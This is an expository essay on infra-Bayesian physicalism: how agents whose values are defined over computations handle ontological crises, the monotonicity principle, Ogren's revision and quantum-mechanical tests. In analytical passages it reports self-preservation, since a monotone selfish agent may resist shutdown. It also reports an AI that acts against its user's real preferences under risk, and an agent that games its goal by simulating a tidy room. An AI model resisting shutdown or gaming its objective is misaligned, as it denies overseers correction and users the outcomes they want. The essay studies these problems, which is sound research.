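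This sounds much like Porter's position, since every hypothesis ends up as a belief about one space. Kosoy even thought the theory might not need physical states. The agent would start with a simplicity prior over beliefs about $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$, restricted to those that the bridge transform leaves unchanged. She keeps the physical states for now because the choice of prior matters, and a natural prior may be one that favours simple physics.

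The two proposals differ in how an ontology relates to the larger space. Porter's space is a union that includes each ontology as a case, so it contains every chair and every atom. Kosoy instead translates each hypothesis into a common space that has no chairs or atoms, and the translation loses whatever makes no difference to which programs run. Defining a loss on the union requires someone to supply a loss for each part. Because Kosoy's hypotheses are translated into the same space, a single loss function on that space assigns an expected loss to every hypothesis that has a translation. Her proposal is therefore a version of the larger-space view for beliefs, though with a different base, and a real alternative to the union for losses.

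Showing that this base is the correct one is harder. Propositions 2.10 to 2.13 show that translations into $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$ fit together well, but other common targets exist. A one-element set is a common target for every ontology, but it is useless because it erases all differences. The histories of a Cartesian agent are another and retain more, but they bring back the bridge rules that physicalism was meant to remove.

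The choice of programs is also a choice of ontology. Kosoy and Appel fix a finite set of programs, and an agent can't notice computations outside it. Adding a program to the set splits every computational universe into several, just as a new act splits the states in Karni and Vierø's model. Being unaware of a program seems less serious than being unaware of a physical theory, because anyone can list the programs of a given language in order of length, and any general-purpose language can simulate any other. An agent that keeps going down the list eventually reaches every program, including those that simulate theories nobody has invented yet.

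A later review posted under *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* goes further and calls computable facts, together with the information the universe contains about computations, the "fundamental ontology" for all beliefs and values. One commenter objected that an ontology of pure information is even less able than ordinary materialism to account for conscious experience, because drinking a wine is different from reading its label. The theorems support using computations as the terms in which an agent compares hypotheses. An agent could do that whatever the world is ultimately made of, so the theorems don't bear on this dispute.

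The objection is more pressing when applied to values. Two worlds that run the same programs with the same outputs are the same element of $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$, so the agent must value them equally, however much they differ physically. A robot can express a preference for the chair being at the table only if the chair being there corresponds to a difference in which programs run or what they output.

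## Stating values in terms of computations

Kosoy and Appel's paperclip machine shows why the robot has to state its preferences this way. The machine's loss function depends only on the number of paperclips, but the states of quantum field theory have no variable for paperclips. Once the machine adopts that theory, it faces an ontological crisis: it can no longer rank its futures. Defining a new loss function on field configurations would only postpone the problem, because the next theory may have a different set Φ of physical states.

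### A fixed ontology for values

The obvious remedy is to choose one ontology for values, $\Phi_0$, and require every hypothesis to include a map

$$\nu : \Phi \to \Phi_0.$$

The loss of a physical state $x$ is then $L(\nu(x))$. For the machine, $\Phi_0$ might list the number, places and colours of all paperclips, and $\nu$ would specify how many paperclips each configuration of fields contains. $\nu$ plays the same role as the earlier dictionary from atoms to furniture, but every hypothesis now has to include its own.

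Kosoy and Appel reject the remedy for two reasons. First, $\nu$ is another long bridge rule, which a simplicity prior penalises. Second, the remedy brings back the acausal attack by the distant agent Mu. Mu could write a record of our paperclips into some simple microscopic feature of its own universe. The map from Mu's physics to $\Phi_0$ would then be short, and the machine might become convinced that the paperclips it cares about are the ones in Mu's record.

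The second reason is similar to the example of the towel over the camera. Once a hypothesis contains $\nu$, the condition "all the paperclips are red" takes only a few more bits to state. So the machine must take seriously the idea that the fine-structure constant doubles when all the paperclips are red, although red paperclips have no special role in physics. It might refuse to paint its paperclips red, or paint them all red, because of an imagined effect on electromagnetism.

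Both objections assume that the prior counts the length of the map $\nu$. If designers wrote $\nu$ by hand for one known theory, they could leave its length out. But they couldn't do this for the theories that cause the crisis, which the machine discovers later.

### A loss on computations

Kosoy and Appel instead attach value to the computations that physical processes carry out. The loss function has the form

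$$L : \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma \to \mathbb{R},$$

so it depends on the outputs of programs, $y$, and on the manifest facts, $\alpha$, which record what the world has computed. The bridge transform turns every hypothesis into a belief about these pairs, so a single loss function works for all of them.

On AXRP, Kosoy described a paperclip maximiser of this kind to Filan. Its designers choose a model of physics in which they can define paperclips, for instance one with solid objects and wire. The relevant programs simulate this model, and the machine's goal is for the world to run simulations that contain many paperclips. An ordinary factory also counts if the model describes it correctly, because what happens there then depends on the outputs of the same programs, so the world runs them by running the factory. When the machine learns quantum field theory, it gains a new hypothesis about which programs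 the world runs, but its loss function stays the same.

The old ontology is therefore kept as a program, which somebody has to write. Kosoy and Appel discuss a diamond-maximising machine whose designers could define diamond by its chemical properties in classical physics or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. The definitions may agree in our universe and disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. They think human preferences are similar, since people mostly value things that involve other people, and a "theory of people" in the brain could take the place of the theory of physics. Kosoy suggested to Filan that a whole society could count as one computation, made up of people and their interactions.

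A shared domain also makes it easy to say when two agents have the same values. A robot with a camera and a robot with a microphone have different sets of possible observations, so a loss defined on one robot's histories is not defined on the other's. Two physicalist agents with the same list of programs have the same values if they have the same function $L$.

### The selfish agent

The simplest construction starts with an ordinary loss function on an agent's own experience. Let a destiny $d$ be a complete record of actions and observations up to a fixed time limit, and let $L(d)$ be its loss. Kosoy and Appel need to turn this into a loss on pairs $(y,\alpha)$. They first collect the experienced histories, $X_{y\alpha}$. A history belongs to this set if the world has run the agent's program at every step of it, and if the actions it records are the ones the program really outputs. Definition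 3.1 then sets

$$L_{\mathrm{phys}}(y,\alpha) = \min_{ha \in X_{y\alpha}}\; \max_{d\,:\,ha \sqsubseteq d} L(d).$$

Here $ha$ is a history $h$ followed by the action $a$, and $ha \sqsubseteq d$ means that the destiny $d$ begins with $ha$. For each experienced history, the agent finds the loss of the worst way it could have continued. It then takes the history for which this loss is lowest.

Suppose the household robot runs for two days, and its loss is the fraction of days on which it sees the chair away from the table.

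| What the world runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| Both days, chair at the table each time | 0 |
| Day one with the chair at the table, then nothing | ½ |
| Day one with the chair away, then nothing | 1 |
| One copy that sees the chair at the table on both days, and one that never does | 0 |

In the second row, the robot stops after a good day and gets the same loss as if the second day had been bad, so death counts as the worst possible continuation. In the last row, the lucky copy alone determines the loss. Kosoy and Appel call the details of this definition somewhat arbitrary, and other formulas could treat copies differently. But treating death as the worst continuation follows from a more general restriction, which also applies to agents that aren't selfish.

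### Hidden states and gliders

A selfish robot would still be satisfied with a photograph of the chair taped over its lens. To make it care about the chair itself, Kosoy and Appel add a set $S$ of states that the agent doesn't observe directly. A rule assigns an observation to each state. A transition program computes the next state from the current state, the agent's action and a choice made by "nature", which stands for everything the model leaves unspecified.

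A history now lists states as well as actions and observations. It is admissible if the agent has experienced the observable part, each observation fits its state, and the world has run the transition program on every step and obtained the recorded result. The loss is again the lowest worst case, now over admissible histories. A photograph over the lens produces the right pixels, but the world runs the transitions for a room with a photograph in it, and the designers can assign that room as high a loss as they like. In another version, the transition program takes no input from the agent, so the agent can affect the loss only because its output is connected with which transitions the world runs.

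Kosoy and Appel's most concrete case is an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. The state of a cell after $t$ steps depends on the starting states of a square of $(2t+1)^2$ cells centred on it, which is 9 cells for one step and 25 for two. For each starting pattern of such a square, there is a program that outputs the later state of the middle cell, so there are 512 programs for one step and about 33.6 million for two.

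The agent considers finite chunks of the grid's history. A chunk $C$ is a set of cells at particular times. For every cell in it, the chunk must also contain all the earlier cells that determine that cell's state. If $h$ says which cells in $C$ are alive, the pair $(C,h)$ is admissible when the world has run the programs that lead from the earlier cells to the later ones, with the outputs that $h$ records. With $Z_\alpha$ for the set of admissible pairs, the loss is

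$$\min_{(C,h)\in Z_\alpha}\; \max_{g\,:\,g|_C = h} L(g),$$

where $g$ ranges over complete histories of the grid that agree with $h$ on the chunk. The agent gets credit for the gliders in the best chunk that the world computes, and assumes the worst about the rest of the grid.

No step of this construction refers to what the computer running the Game of Life is made of. A theory of physics resembles a cellular automaton whose rules are partly unknown, so Kosoy and Appel expect the same method to work for diamonds. They do not know how to extend the method to theories that involve chance.

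### Scoring a policy

The agent now has beliefs and losses about the same set and can compare policies. It starts from $\mathrm{Br}(\zeta)$, the average of its transformed hypotheses under the prior $\zeta$, with the physical states left out. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, it keeps only the contributions that put all their mass on a set $C^\pi$ of pairs $(y,\alpha)$ that fit the policy. The score is the highest expected loss among them:

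$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi) = \max\big\{\theta(L) \;:\; \theta \in \mathrm{Br}(\zeta),\ \operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq C^\pi\big\}.$$

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest score. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses, and its loss is 0 if the world runs the program for "chair at the table" and 1 if it doesn't. Locking the door adds nothing to the loss.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Worst case if the robot locks the door | Worst case if it doesn't |
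|---|---|---|---|
| The robot guards the chair | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The world does not run the robot's program | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 0.2 | 0.68 |

The second hypothesis adds 0.2 to both totals, so it does not affect the choice. For most loss functions, the robot's policy also hardly changes the loss under a hypothesis in which the world runs the robot on every possible input, because each experience then occurs whatever the robot does. Hypotheses that predict too many versions of the agent therefore have little influence, which is useful because such hypotheses explain any observation.

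If there is a boundary between agent and environment, physicalism should give the same answers as the Cartesian theory. Kosoy and Appel prove that it does for a selfish agent, provided the environment responds only to what the agent actually does. This equality fails when a predictor simulates the agent. In counterfactual mugging, Omega may run the agent's program on the coin toss result that did not occur. A selfish physicalist counts this run among its own experiences, so the simulated result can determine its loss. Kosoy and Appel expect that agents with less selfish values can avoid this effect, but they have not worked this out.

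They also use the score to measure an agent's intelligence as the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as the agent's own. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that only one random policy in 1,024 can match has an intelligence of 10. The score is meaningful only relative to a prior, a loss function and a way of drawing random policies.

### Which memories to trust

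The set $C^\pi$ still needs a definition. The naive choice includes a pair $(y,\alpha)$ if the agent's program outputs what the policy prescribes on every possible history:

$$C^\pi_{\mathrm{naive}} = \{(y,\alpha) \;:\; G^y(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for all } h\},$$

where $G^y(h)$ is the action that the agent's program takes after history $h$ according to $y$. This is how updateless decision theory would do it.

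The naive definition causes trouble because somebody could start the robot's program with false memories. Suppose a prankster runs a copy that remembers finding the chair by the window every morning for a year, although that never happened. The robot's policy for a year of such memories also governs this copy. The robot then has to consider how its choice would turn out in the prankster's world, and cannot simply treat the memories as evidence about chairs. Kosoy and Appel conclude that this definition allows no guarantee about learning, because an agent has to trust its memory to learn.

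Their "fair" definition restricts the condition to real histories:

$$C^\pi_{\mathrm{fair}} = \{(y,\alpha) \;:\; G^y(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for all } h \in H_{y\alpha}\}.$$

A history belongs to $H_{y\alpha}$ if the world has run the agent's program on every earlier part of it, and the program took the actions that the history records. If the agent has a computer for experiments, the computer must also have given correct results. The robot treats the behaviour of the prankster's copy like any other external event.

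Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break continuity. Kosoy answered that the continuity is logical. The program's input is a sequence of actions and observations, and if the sequence resumes where it left off, the gap doesn't matter.

Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative. Their one result in its favour is that the set doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes after histories the policy would never produce. This resembles pseudocausality, the rule that an environment must not punish an agent for its plans in situations that cannot arise, and they would like to know how the two conditions are related.

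### More computation is never worse

The bridge transform can show that a program runs but never that it does not. Suppose the robot would prefer that the world not run a certain program. Its beliefs always allow for the program running, and it judges every policy by the worst case, so it assumes the program runs whatever it does. From this, Kosoy and Appel conclude the monotonicity principle: a loss function can affect the agent's choices only if it never rises when the world runs more programs.

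Kosoy explained it to a reader with an agent that cares about only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent has no memory, so it can't experience going from one to the other. Let $\alpha_\varnothing$ be the manifest facts if the world runs neither experience, $\alpha_R$ if it runs only the red one, $\alpha_G$ if it runs only the green one, and $\alpha_{RG}$ if it runs both. The principle requires

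$$L(\alpha_\varnothing) \ge L(\alpha_R), \quad L(\alpha_\varnothing) \ge L(\alpha_G), \quad L(\alpha_R) \ge L(\alpha_{RG}), \quad L(\alpha_G) \ge L(\alpha_{RG}).$$

The agent may like red much more than green, or not care about green at all, but it can't dislike either.

If designers give the agent a loss function that breaks these rules, the agent behaves as if it had a different one. In the new function, the loss in each case is the highest loss among all cases with the same outputs in which the world computes at least as much (Kosoy and Appel, Proposition 3.1).

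| What the world runs | Intended loss | Effective loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Green only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The designers wanted the agent to prefer no experience at all to the green room. But in effect, it is indifferent between them, because it can never be sure that it has avoided the green room.

Under the principle, death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of the agent can never do harm. Kosoy and Appel note that this is a reason to doubt that such an agent could be made to accept being shut down. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about, and adding a separate world can never be bad, however miserable its inhabitants. These comparisons strictly hold only when the outputs of programs are fixed, but Kosoy doesn't think the dependence on outputs changes the conclusions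 much.

People don't seem to have preferences like these, since they can imagine worlds worse than nothing. When a reader asked how the theory could then model humans, Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know.

Kosoy and Appel suggest that the damage may be small in practice. They imagine an AI that has learned a user's loss function and acts on the monotone version of it. The AI goes wrong if it must choose between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but they argue that something must already have gone terribly wrong to leave only these options. It can also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, but it would usually have no reason to do so. The one exception they found is an AI that serves several users. It might build a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities.

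The first part of this defence does not account for risk. Suppose a user assigns a loss of 0 to a good future, 0.5 to extinction and 1 to a future of torture. Plan A leads to a good future with probability 0.9 and to extinction with probability 0.1. Plan B leads to a good future with probability 0.91 and to torture with probability 0.09. The user's expected loss is 0.05 for A and 0.09 for B. The monotone version raises the loss of extinction to 1, so the AI calculates 0.1 for A and 0.09 for B, and chooses B. Both plans will most likely lead to a good future, so the AI can face such a choice before anything has gone wrong.

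### Four replies to the principle

Kosoy and Appel offered four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. The first is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. People took centuries to stop regarding their minds as a special part of nature, and their values may still reflect the older view. If so, a theory of human values might have to describe Cartesian agents who live in a physical universe.

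Kosoy later sketched such a theory, whose agents she calls transcartesian. The AI gives special status to one reference agent, the user, rather than to itself. Each hypothesis must include a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations, and the loss function may depend on these in any way. The map is another bridge rule, with all the drawbacks that physicalism was meant to avoid, so the AI might come to believe in an unlikely simulation. Kosoy doesn't regard this as a failure of alignment, because the user would find the same simulation convincing. But a user might still prefer an AI that avoids the mistake.

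The second response is that the formalism is wrong. It could be changed to discard every member of the transformed belief in which the world computes more than it has to. Kosoy and Appel criticized this change as a shortcut in 2021. The change breaks the rule that a finer description never contradicts a coarser one, and they expected it to harm learning.

The third response is that an apparent preference for not existing could be a belief about what follows death. An agent has never died before, so if it is open-minded, it gives some probability to something happening afterwards. It may then rank death above the worst possible life. This accounts for some preferences but ties them to strange beliefs, whereas a person can prefer death to torture without expecting an afterlife.

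The last response is to accept the consequences. One reader found this natural and suggested that the contrary intuition comes from evolution. On this account, human ancestors had to avoid certain disasters above almost everything else, so they evolved an aversion to suffering strong enough that it can turn into a wish not to exist. The reader thought this wish was a side effect that would not survive full reflection, but was not very confident in the idea. Explaining where a preference came from doesn't show that it is mistaken, and evolution could equally explain the wish to stay alive.

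### Ogren's version without monotonicity

Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory without the principle in April 2025. By his account, Kosoy came up with all of the mathematics. A hypothesis is now any ultracontribution Θ on pairs $(y,\alpha)$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\operatorname{supp}\Theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma, \qquad \chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\Theta \subseteq \Theta \ \text{ for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma.$$

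Both come from the definition of the bridge transform, but now apply to the hypothesis itself. If Θ allows universe 1 to have the correct outputs while nothing in the physical world distinguishes universes 1, 2 and 3, then it must also allow universe 2 or universe 3 to have them. In Ogren's example, an agent cannot be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the world has computed it.

Kosoy reads the second condition as two requirements. If the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first must run too. If two programs are logically equivalent, the world runs either both or neither. Neither requirement implies that any program might be running, so the monotonicity principle no longer follows.

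The agent still needs a way to get such a hypothesis from a theory of physics. Ogren renames the original operation the liberal bridge transform and defines a conservative one. The conservative transform first keeps only the maximal members of the liberal one, in which no mass could move to a larger set of manifest facts. It then adds everything that results from changing the outputs, and enlarges the set to make it closed, convex and downward closed again.

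The two transforms differ when a lamp's behavior doesn't depend on a program's output. The liberal transform then leaves open whether the program runs, while under the conservative transform it certainly doesn't. If the lamp reveals the output, the program certainly runs under both transforms. Kosoy describes the new rule as assuming that a program does not run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

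The robot can now prefer that a program not run, and any function on $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$ can serve as its loss. An agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by the copy that fares best. Ogren also points out that such an agent can worry about "mindcrime", the harm done by simulating a suffering person in too much detail. To avoid it, the agent could estimate the person's responses with rough rules instead of running the full computation. A monotone agent has no reason to do this, because it can't count an additional computation as a harm.

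Much of the old structure carries over to the new hypotheses. Their mixtures and intersections are also valid hypotheses, though Kosoy says this was not true of intersections before. Applying the conservative transform to a valid hypothesis, with the manifest facts as the physical states, returns the same hypothesis. Every valid hypothesis comes from some theory of physics in this way.

In the new version, making a belief more specific does not always make the transformed belief more specific. Ogren's own counterexample has one physical state and a program with two possible outputs. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program does not run. If it then becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the program does run, which its earlier transformed belief had ruled out.

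The same thing happens when the robot refines its ontology. Suppose the lamp ignores the program but the timer's hum reveals the output. A robot that knows only about the lamp is certain that the program does not run, while a robot that also hears the hum is certain that it does. Under the liberal transform, the second belief lies inside the first, so an agent can recognise both as descriptions of the same room. Under the conservative transform, the two beliefs share only the empty contribution and the robot cannot hold both, which is the same defect that the disjoint union of ontologies had.

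The liberal transform relates coarse and fine ontologies well, but it rules out ordinary preferences. The conservative transform permits them, but a coarse description can then contradict a fine one. Kosoy and Appel rejected nearly the same construction in 2021 because of this problem. A robot could reduce the problem by keeping some Knightian uncertainty about details it hasn't described, such as an unknown hum, but then it again couldn't rule out that the program runs.

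### Is everything of value a computation?

Both versions assume that an agent's values depend only on which computations run and what they output. Such an agent must value a thing and a simulation of it equally. Filan asked Kosoy to compare two worlds. One runs on quantum mechanics and contains a computer that simulates a classical world. The other runs on classical mechanics and contains a computer that simulates the quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the loss function can't really assign them different losses. The agent also can't want chairs if the world is fundamentally classical and sofas if it is fundamentally quantum.

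She said some people may find this liberating. If physicists discovered that everybody is a pattern in some deeper layer of reality, few people would stop caring about their friends. Any new theory could undermine a value that depended on the bottom layer of physics, which is how the ontological crisis began.

The assumption is less attractive for machines meant to do something in the physical world. An agent that wants gliders can run the Game of Life from a starting pattern full of gliders. Similarly, if the household robot's loss depends on a program that simulates a room, the robot could run a simulation of a tidy room and leave the chair by the window. Its designers could require a simulation so detailed, or so closely tied to the people in the house, that moving the chair is easier than running it. But they would have to anticipate the easier substitutes, much as they had to anticipate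 the photograph over the lens.

Manifest facts don't record how often a program runs, so a second village exactly like the first adds no value. A person who thinks two happy villages are better than one can't express this view unless the villages differ in a way that changes which programs run.

A more fundamental objection is that pure information can't account for conscious experience. If so, two worlds could run the same programs even though people feel something in one and nobody feels anything in the other, and the agent would still have to value them equally.

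A computationalist replies that no such pair of worlds is possible, because an experience consists only of running the right program. The mathematics is not evidence for or against this reply, because the definition of the loss function already assumes the answer. Designers who are unsure can give less weight to programs they suspect lack experience, but they can't give more weight to a brain than to a computer running the same program, even if they think it quite likely that only the brain feels anything.

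### Learning inside the world

Physicalist agents still have no proven regret bounds, and Ogren calls the missing connection with learning theory the biggest remaining gap. On AXRP, Kosoy described the simplest result she would expect. If an agent can do an experiment that reveals which kind of world it is in, and gives up almost nothing by doing it, the agent should do about as well as if it had known the answer from the start. The same should hold for a computation that the agent can run on its own computer without giving anything up. These conditions exclude traps and the many cases in which the agent must give up a lot to find out.

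In later notes, Kosoy proposed a definition of learning that doesn't require an agent to learn which physical world it is in. Because of traps, she says, an agent can't in general learn this, but it can learn about mathematics if it has enough computing power. In her proposed agent, a Simulator runs computational experiments, a Learner chooses the experiments and writes a program, and a Controller uses that program to act in the world. The agent's beliefs about physics, given the mathematics, stay fixed during training. The agent learns successfully if, as the time for computation grows, its average loss approaches what it could achieve with a correct hypothesis about the mathematics.

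The Learner has to choose some of its experiments at random, since otherwise Murphy could make the computations behave differently in exactly the cases the Learner samples. But if the world runs many copies of the agent, some copy will probably draw an unlucky sample, so a failure that is rare for any one copy becomes nearly certain to occur somewhere. Kosoy therefore lets the agent's score be that of a nearby policy plus the distance between the two. If the agent's random choices differ from those of a good policy by a total variation distance of 0.01, its score is at most 0.01 worse than that policy's.

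She expects such an agent to treat some puzzles about predictors in a new way. In one version of counterfactual mugging, a computation, such as finding a digit of π, replaces the coin flip. An agent that faces the same digit repeatedly eventually learns it and stops paying. If each round uses a new digit, the agent keeps paying, as updateless decision theory recommends. She has not yet stated the exact condition that separates the two cases.

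The definition also requires the agent to ignore the side effects of its experiments, because it can't experiment freely if some of the computations are bad. But under the theory, a simulated person matters as much as any other. Ogren suggests letting the agent disregard the harm done by computations on a single trusted computer. This would make learning possible, but it would exempt the computer where the agent is most likely to simulate people.

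Kosoy thinks learning is still asymmetric without the monotonicity principle, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't learn with confidence that one isn't. An agent of Ogren's kind may want a program not to run and believe from the start that it doesn't, but its observations could never give it much assurance that it's right.

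## Quantum mechanics as a test

Unlike the physical theories in the examples so far, quantum mechanics cannot be written out in a small table, and it is a hard case for an agent whose values are about chairs.

In quantum mechanics, the state of a system is a vector of length 1. The simplest system, a qubit, has a vector with two components, called amplitudes, one for each of the outcomes 0 and 1. The Born rule gives the probability of an outcome as the squared length of the part of the vector that belongs to that outcome, so two amplitudes of $1/\sqrt2$ give each outcome a probability of ½. Between measurements, the vector evolves unitarily, which preserves lengths and angles.

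Suppose a machine measures a qubit at night and moves the robot's chair from the table to the window if the result is 1. If the whole room evolves unitarily, its state in the morning is a superposition, the sum of a vector with the chair at the table and a vector with the chair by the window. The robot's loss function is defined for each of the two positions but not for the superposition.

Quantum mechanics raises a problem similar to the one atoms caused, but unlike the atomic ontology, it has no agreed list of states. Physicists agree on the probability of each result of each quantum measurement, but they disagree about what exists when nobody is measuring. The theory also gives no joint probabilities for measurements that cannot be made together, such as those of a particle's position and momentum. A physicalist hypothesis needs a set Φ of physical states, and choosing Φ requires taking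 a position on these questions.

### What the rival interpretations leave undecided

In a review posted under *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy attributes the puzzle of interpreting quantum mechanics to the lack of a rigorous theory of knowledge and metaphysics, and treats quantum mechanics as a test of her own theory. She objects to the older interpretations mostly because of what they would imply an agent should do.

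Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the state collapses after each observation to the part that matches the result, and the Born rule gives the probability of each result. This is enough for an agent that cares only about what it observes. But Kosoy says that if the robot cares about a chair in a room it will never see again, the interpretation gives it no well-defined expected loss.

The many-worlds interpretation drops the collapse. Every result occurs, each in its own branch of the universal state, and the chair has a definite place in each branch. Kosoy objects that the theory does not determine how likely the robot is to find itself in a given branch, unless its defenders borrow the Copenhagen probabilities. An agent could do without them if its losses were defined directly on quantum states, as an operator whose average value it tries to keep low. But a robot whose losses were originally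 defined on furniture would not know which operator to use, so it would face an ontological crisis again.

The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation adds particles that always have definite positions and whose motion is determined by the quantum state. It has both definite chairs and definite probabilities. However, an agent's observations must then depend only on positions, not momenta, which Kosoy thinks is probably false even for humans. The theory also needs a preferred frame of reference, which conflicts with relativity. She argues that the experiences of people moving very fast relative to that frame would then have no value.

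### Szucs's construction

Szucs reduces the agent to a policy and a memory tape. At each step, the agent makes a fixed measurement of its environment, the policy picks an action, and the tape records both. The action then changes the environment. The agent and its environment evolve unitarily together, without wave function collapse.

The only programs in the model are the agent's responses, one for each history of observations. A computational universe is therefore a policy. With a single step, two possible observations (0 and 1) and two actions (A and B), the four policies are AA, AB, BA and BB. The first letter is the response to 0 and the second is the response to 1.

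A physical state lists a result for every possible measurement of the agent and environment together, at every time. For each policy, the Born rule fixes the probabilities of each measurement's results. The hypothesis assumes nothing about how the results of different measurements are correlated. For example, if two measurements each give "yes" with probability ½, the probability that both do can be anything from 0 to ½. Kosoy considers this natural because quantum mechanics has no joint distribution for measurements that cannot be made together. The agent also has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy, which Szucs compares to free will.

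The bridge transform then turns this hypothesis into a belief about which of the agent's responses the world computes. The manifest facts are a set of policies. If every policy in the set responds to 0 with A, the world contains a copy of the agent that saw 0 and chose A. If the set includes both AA and BA, which differ only in their response to 0, no copy saw 0, because nothing physical depends on what such a copy would have done.

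### How likely is it that nobody sees an event?

Szucs's Theorem 4.19 bounds the highest probability that no copy of the agent sees a given event. The bounds depend on $p$, the event's probability under the Copenhagen interpretation. Worked out from the lemmas in his proof, the bounds are

$$1-\sqrt{p(2-p)} \;\le\; \overline{P}(\text{no copy sees the event}) \;\le\; 1-p.$$

The upper bound needs only one measurement, the reading of the memory tape at the end. With probability $p$ the tape shows the event together with the agent's actions. A policy that would have acted differently could not have produced this tape, so the response is manifest and a copy exists. The case with no copy therefore has probability at most $1-p$. The other measurements can only lower this number, since a finer description never makes the transformed belief less informative.

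For the lower bound, compare the agent's policy with one that differs from it only after the event. The two policies lead to state vectors that share a part with squared length $1-p$. The remaining parts, with squared length $p$, are perpendicular because the tapes in them show different actions. The inner product of the two vectors is therefore $1-p$. By a standard result, no measurement can separate two such states by a total variation distance of more than

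$$\sqrt{1-(1-p)^2}=\sqrt{p(2-p)}.$$

The overlap of the two distributions is thus at least $1-\sqrt{p(2-p)}$ for every measurement. As in the lamp example, this overlap can leave undetermined which policy is the true one. Because the hypothesis doesn't restrict correlations, a single contribution can leave this undetermined for all measurements at once.

| Copenhagen probability of the event | Lower bound | Upper bound |
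|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.9986 | 0.999999 |
| 0.01 | 0.859 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The bounds are close together for very rare and very common events and far apart for events in between. The close bounds on rare events are enough for statistical tests, which rely on such events. Suppose the agent measures 1,000 qubits, each with equal chances of 0 and 1. The Copenhagen probability of at least 600 zeros is about one in seven billion. By the theorem, the highest probability that no copy sees such a result is at least 0.99998.

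The theorem shows that the agent's belief, which is a set of contributions, allows copies that see freak results to be almost certainly absent. Other contributions in the set include such copies. Kosoy summarises the finding more strongly, saying that only some branches exist, according to a well-defined probability distribution, and that any statistical test will confirm the Copenhagen probabilities in the limit for all copies of the agent. For a selfish agent's decisions, the case that matters is the one where the freak copies are almost certainly absent. The agent's loss never rises when more copies exist, so Murphy always picks a contribution with as few copies as possible.

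### Two copies from one qubit

Szucs at first considered two stronger claims, but a single-qubit example refutes both. The first was that the highest probability that no copy sees an event is exactly $1-p$, as the Copenhagen interpretation would suggest. The second was that only one copy exists, so that two incompatible histories never both occur.

The qubit starts with equal amplitudes for 0 and 1. The agent measures it once and follows the policy AA, and neither action changes the environment. There are four possible combinations of observation and action. If the components of the state vector stand for 0A, 0B, 1A and 1B in that order, three of the policies lead to the states

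$$\psi_{AA}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,0,1,0),\quad \psi_{BA}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,1,1,0),\quad \psi_{BB}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,1,0,1).$$

Now consider a measurement with two results, "yes" for the direction $v=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}}(3,-1,1,1)$ and "no" for everything perpendicular to it.

| Result | AA | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ⅔ | 0 | 0 |
| No | ⅓ | 1 | 1 |

If no copy saw 0, the manifest facts must include a policy that responds to 0 with B, which means BA or BB. Neither is compatible with "yes", so the probability that no copy saw 0 is at most ⅓, while the Copenhagen interpretation gives ½.

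Other measurements lower the figure further. One separates AA from BB completely, because their states are perpendicular. The states of AA and BA have an inner product of ½, so the best measurement for telling them apart leaves an overlap of $1-\sqrt{3/4}\approx 0.134$. This equals the theorem's lower bound for $p=½$, as Szucs remarks.

The same limit applies to the observation 1. If each of the two copies is missing with probability at most 0.134, the probability that at least one is missing is at most 0.268. With a single copy, that probability would have to be 1, because one of the two observations would always be missing. Szucs himself uses one measurement with three results, which is enough to lower the probability to ½. He concludes that the theory is a form of many-worlds interpretation, but one that can assign probabilities to sets of branches.

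The additional copies depend on measurements that hardly anyone could carry out. To measure along $v$, an experimenter would need control over a superposition of agents with different memories. If the list of physical states contained only readings of the tape, the highest probability that no copy saw 0 would be exactly ½, and the belief would allow just one copy. Szucs treats all measurements alike, so he doesn't have to privilege some of them as Bohm's theory does, but this is also why the agent has additional copies.

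The number of actions matters too. Szucs suggests that both refuted claims might hold in the limit of infinitely many actions, though he has not proved it. With more actions, the manifest facts can leave more alternative policies open. Strangely, the model allows the chance that a copy exists to depend on how many actions the agent could have taken.

In Szucs's model, branches can also disappear. Loosely speaking, the world may run the agent up to some point and then stop running it on every continuation. More precisely, the highest probability that no copy of the agent sees the first half of a history can be lower than the highest probability that no copy sees any of its continuations. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, an agent that has seen the first half is certain to see some second half. Szucs says this difference deserves further study.

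### Agreement in the long run

These differences affect decisions. Suppose that in the qubit example, an agent's loss is 0 if it sees 0 and 1 if it sees 1. A Copenhagen agent expects a loss of ½. A selfish physicalist agent's loss is the lowest loss among its copies, so it is 1 only if no copy sees 0, and its worst-case expected loss is 0.134. By this measure, the gamble is better than a certain loss of 0.3, but for the Copenhagen agent it is worse.

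Repeating the measurement doesn't help here. Neither action changes the qubit, so the first result recurs in every later round and the difference in total loss grows with the number of rounds. The two theories can agree only if the agent can recover from an unlucky first result.

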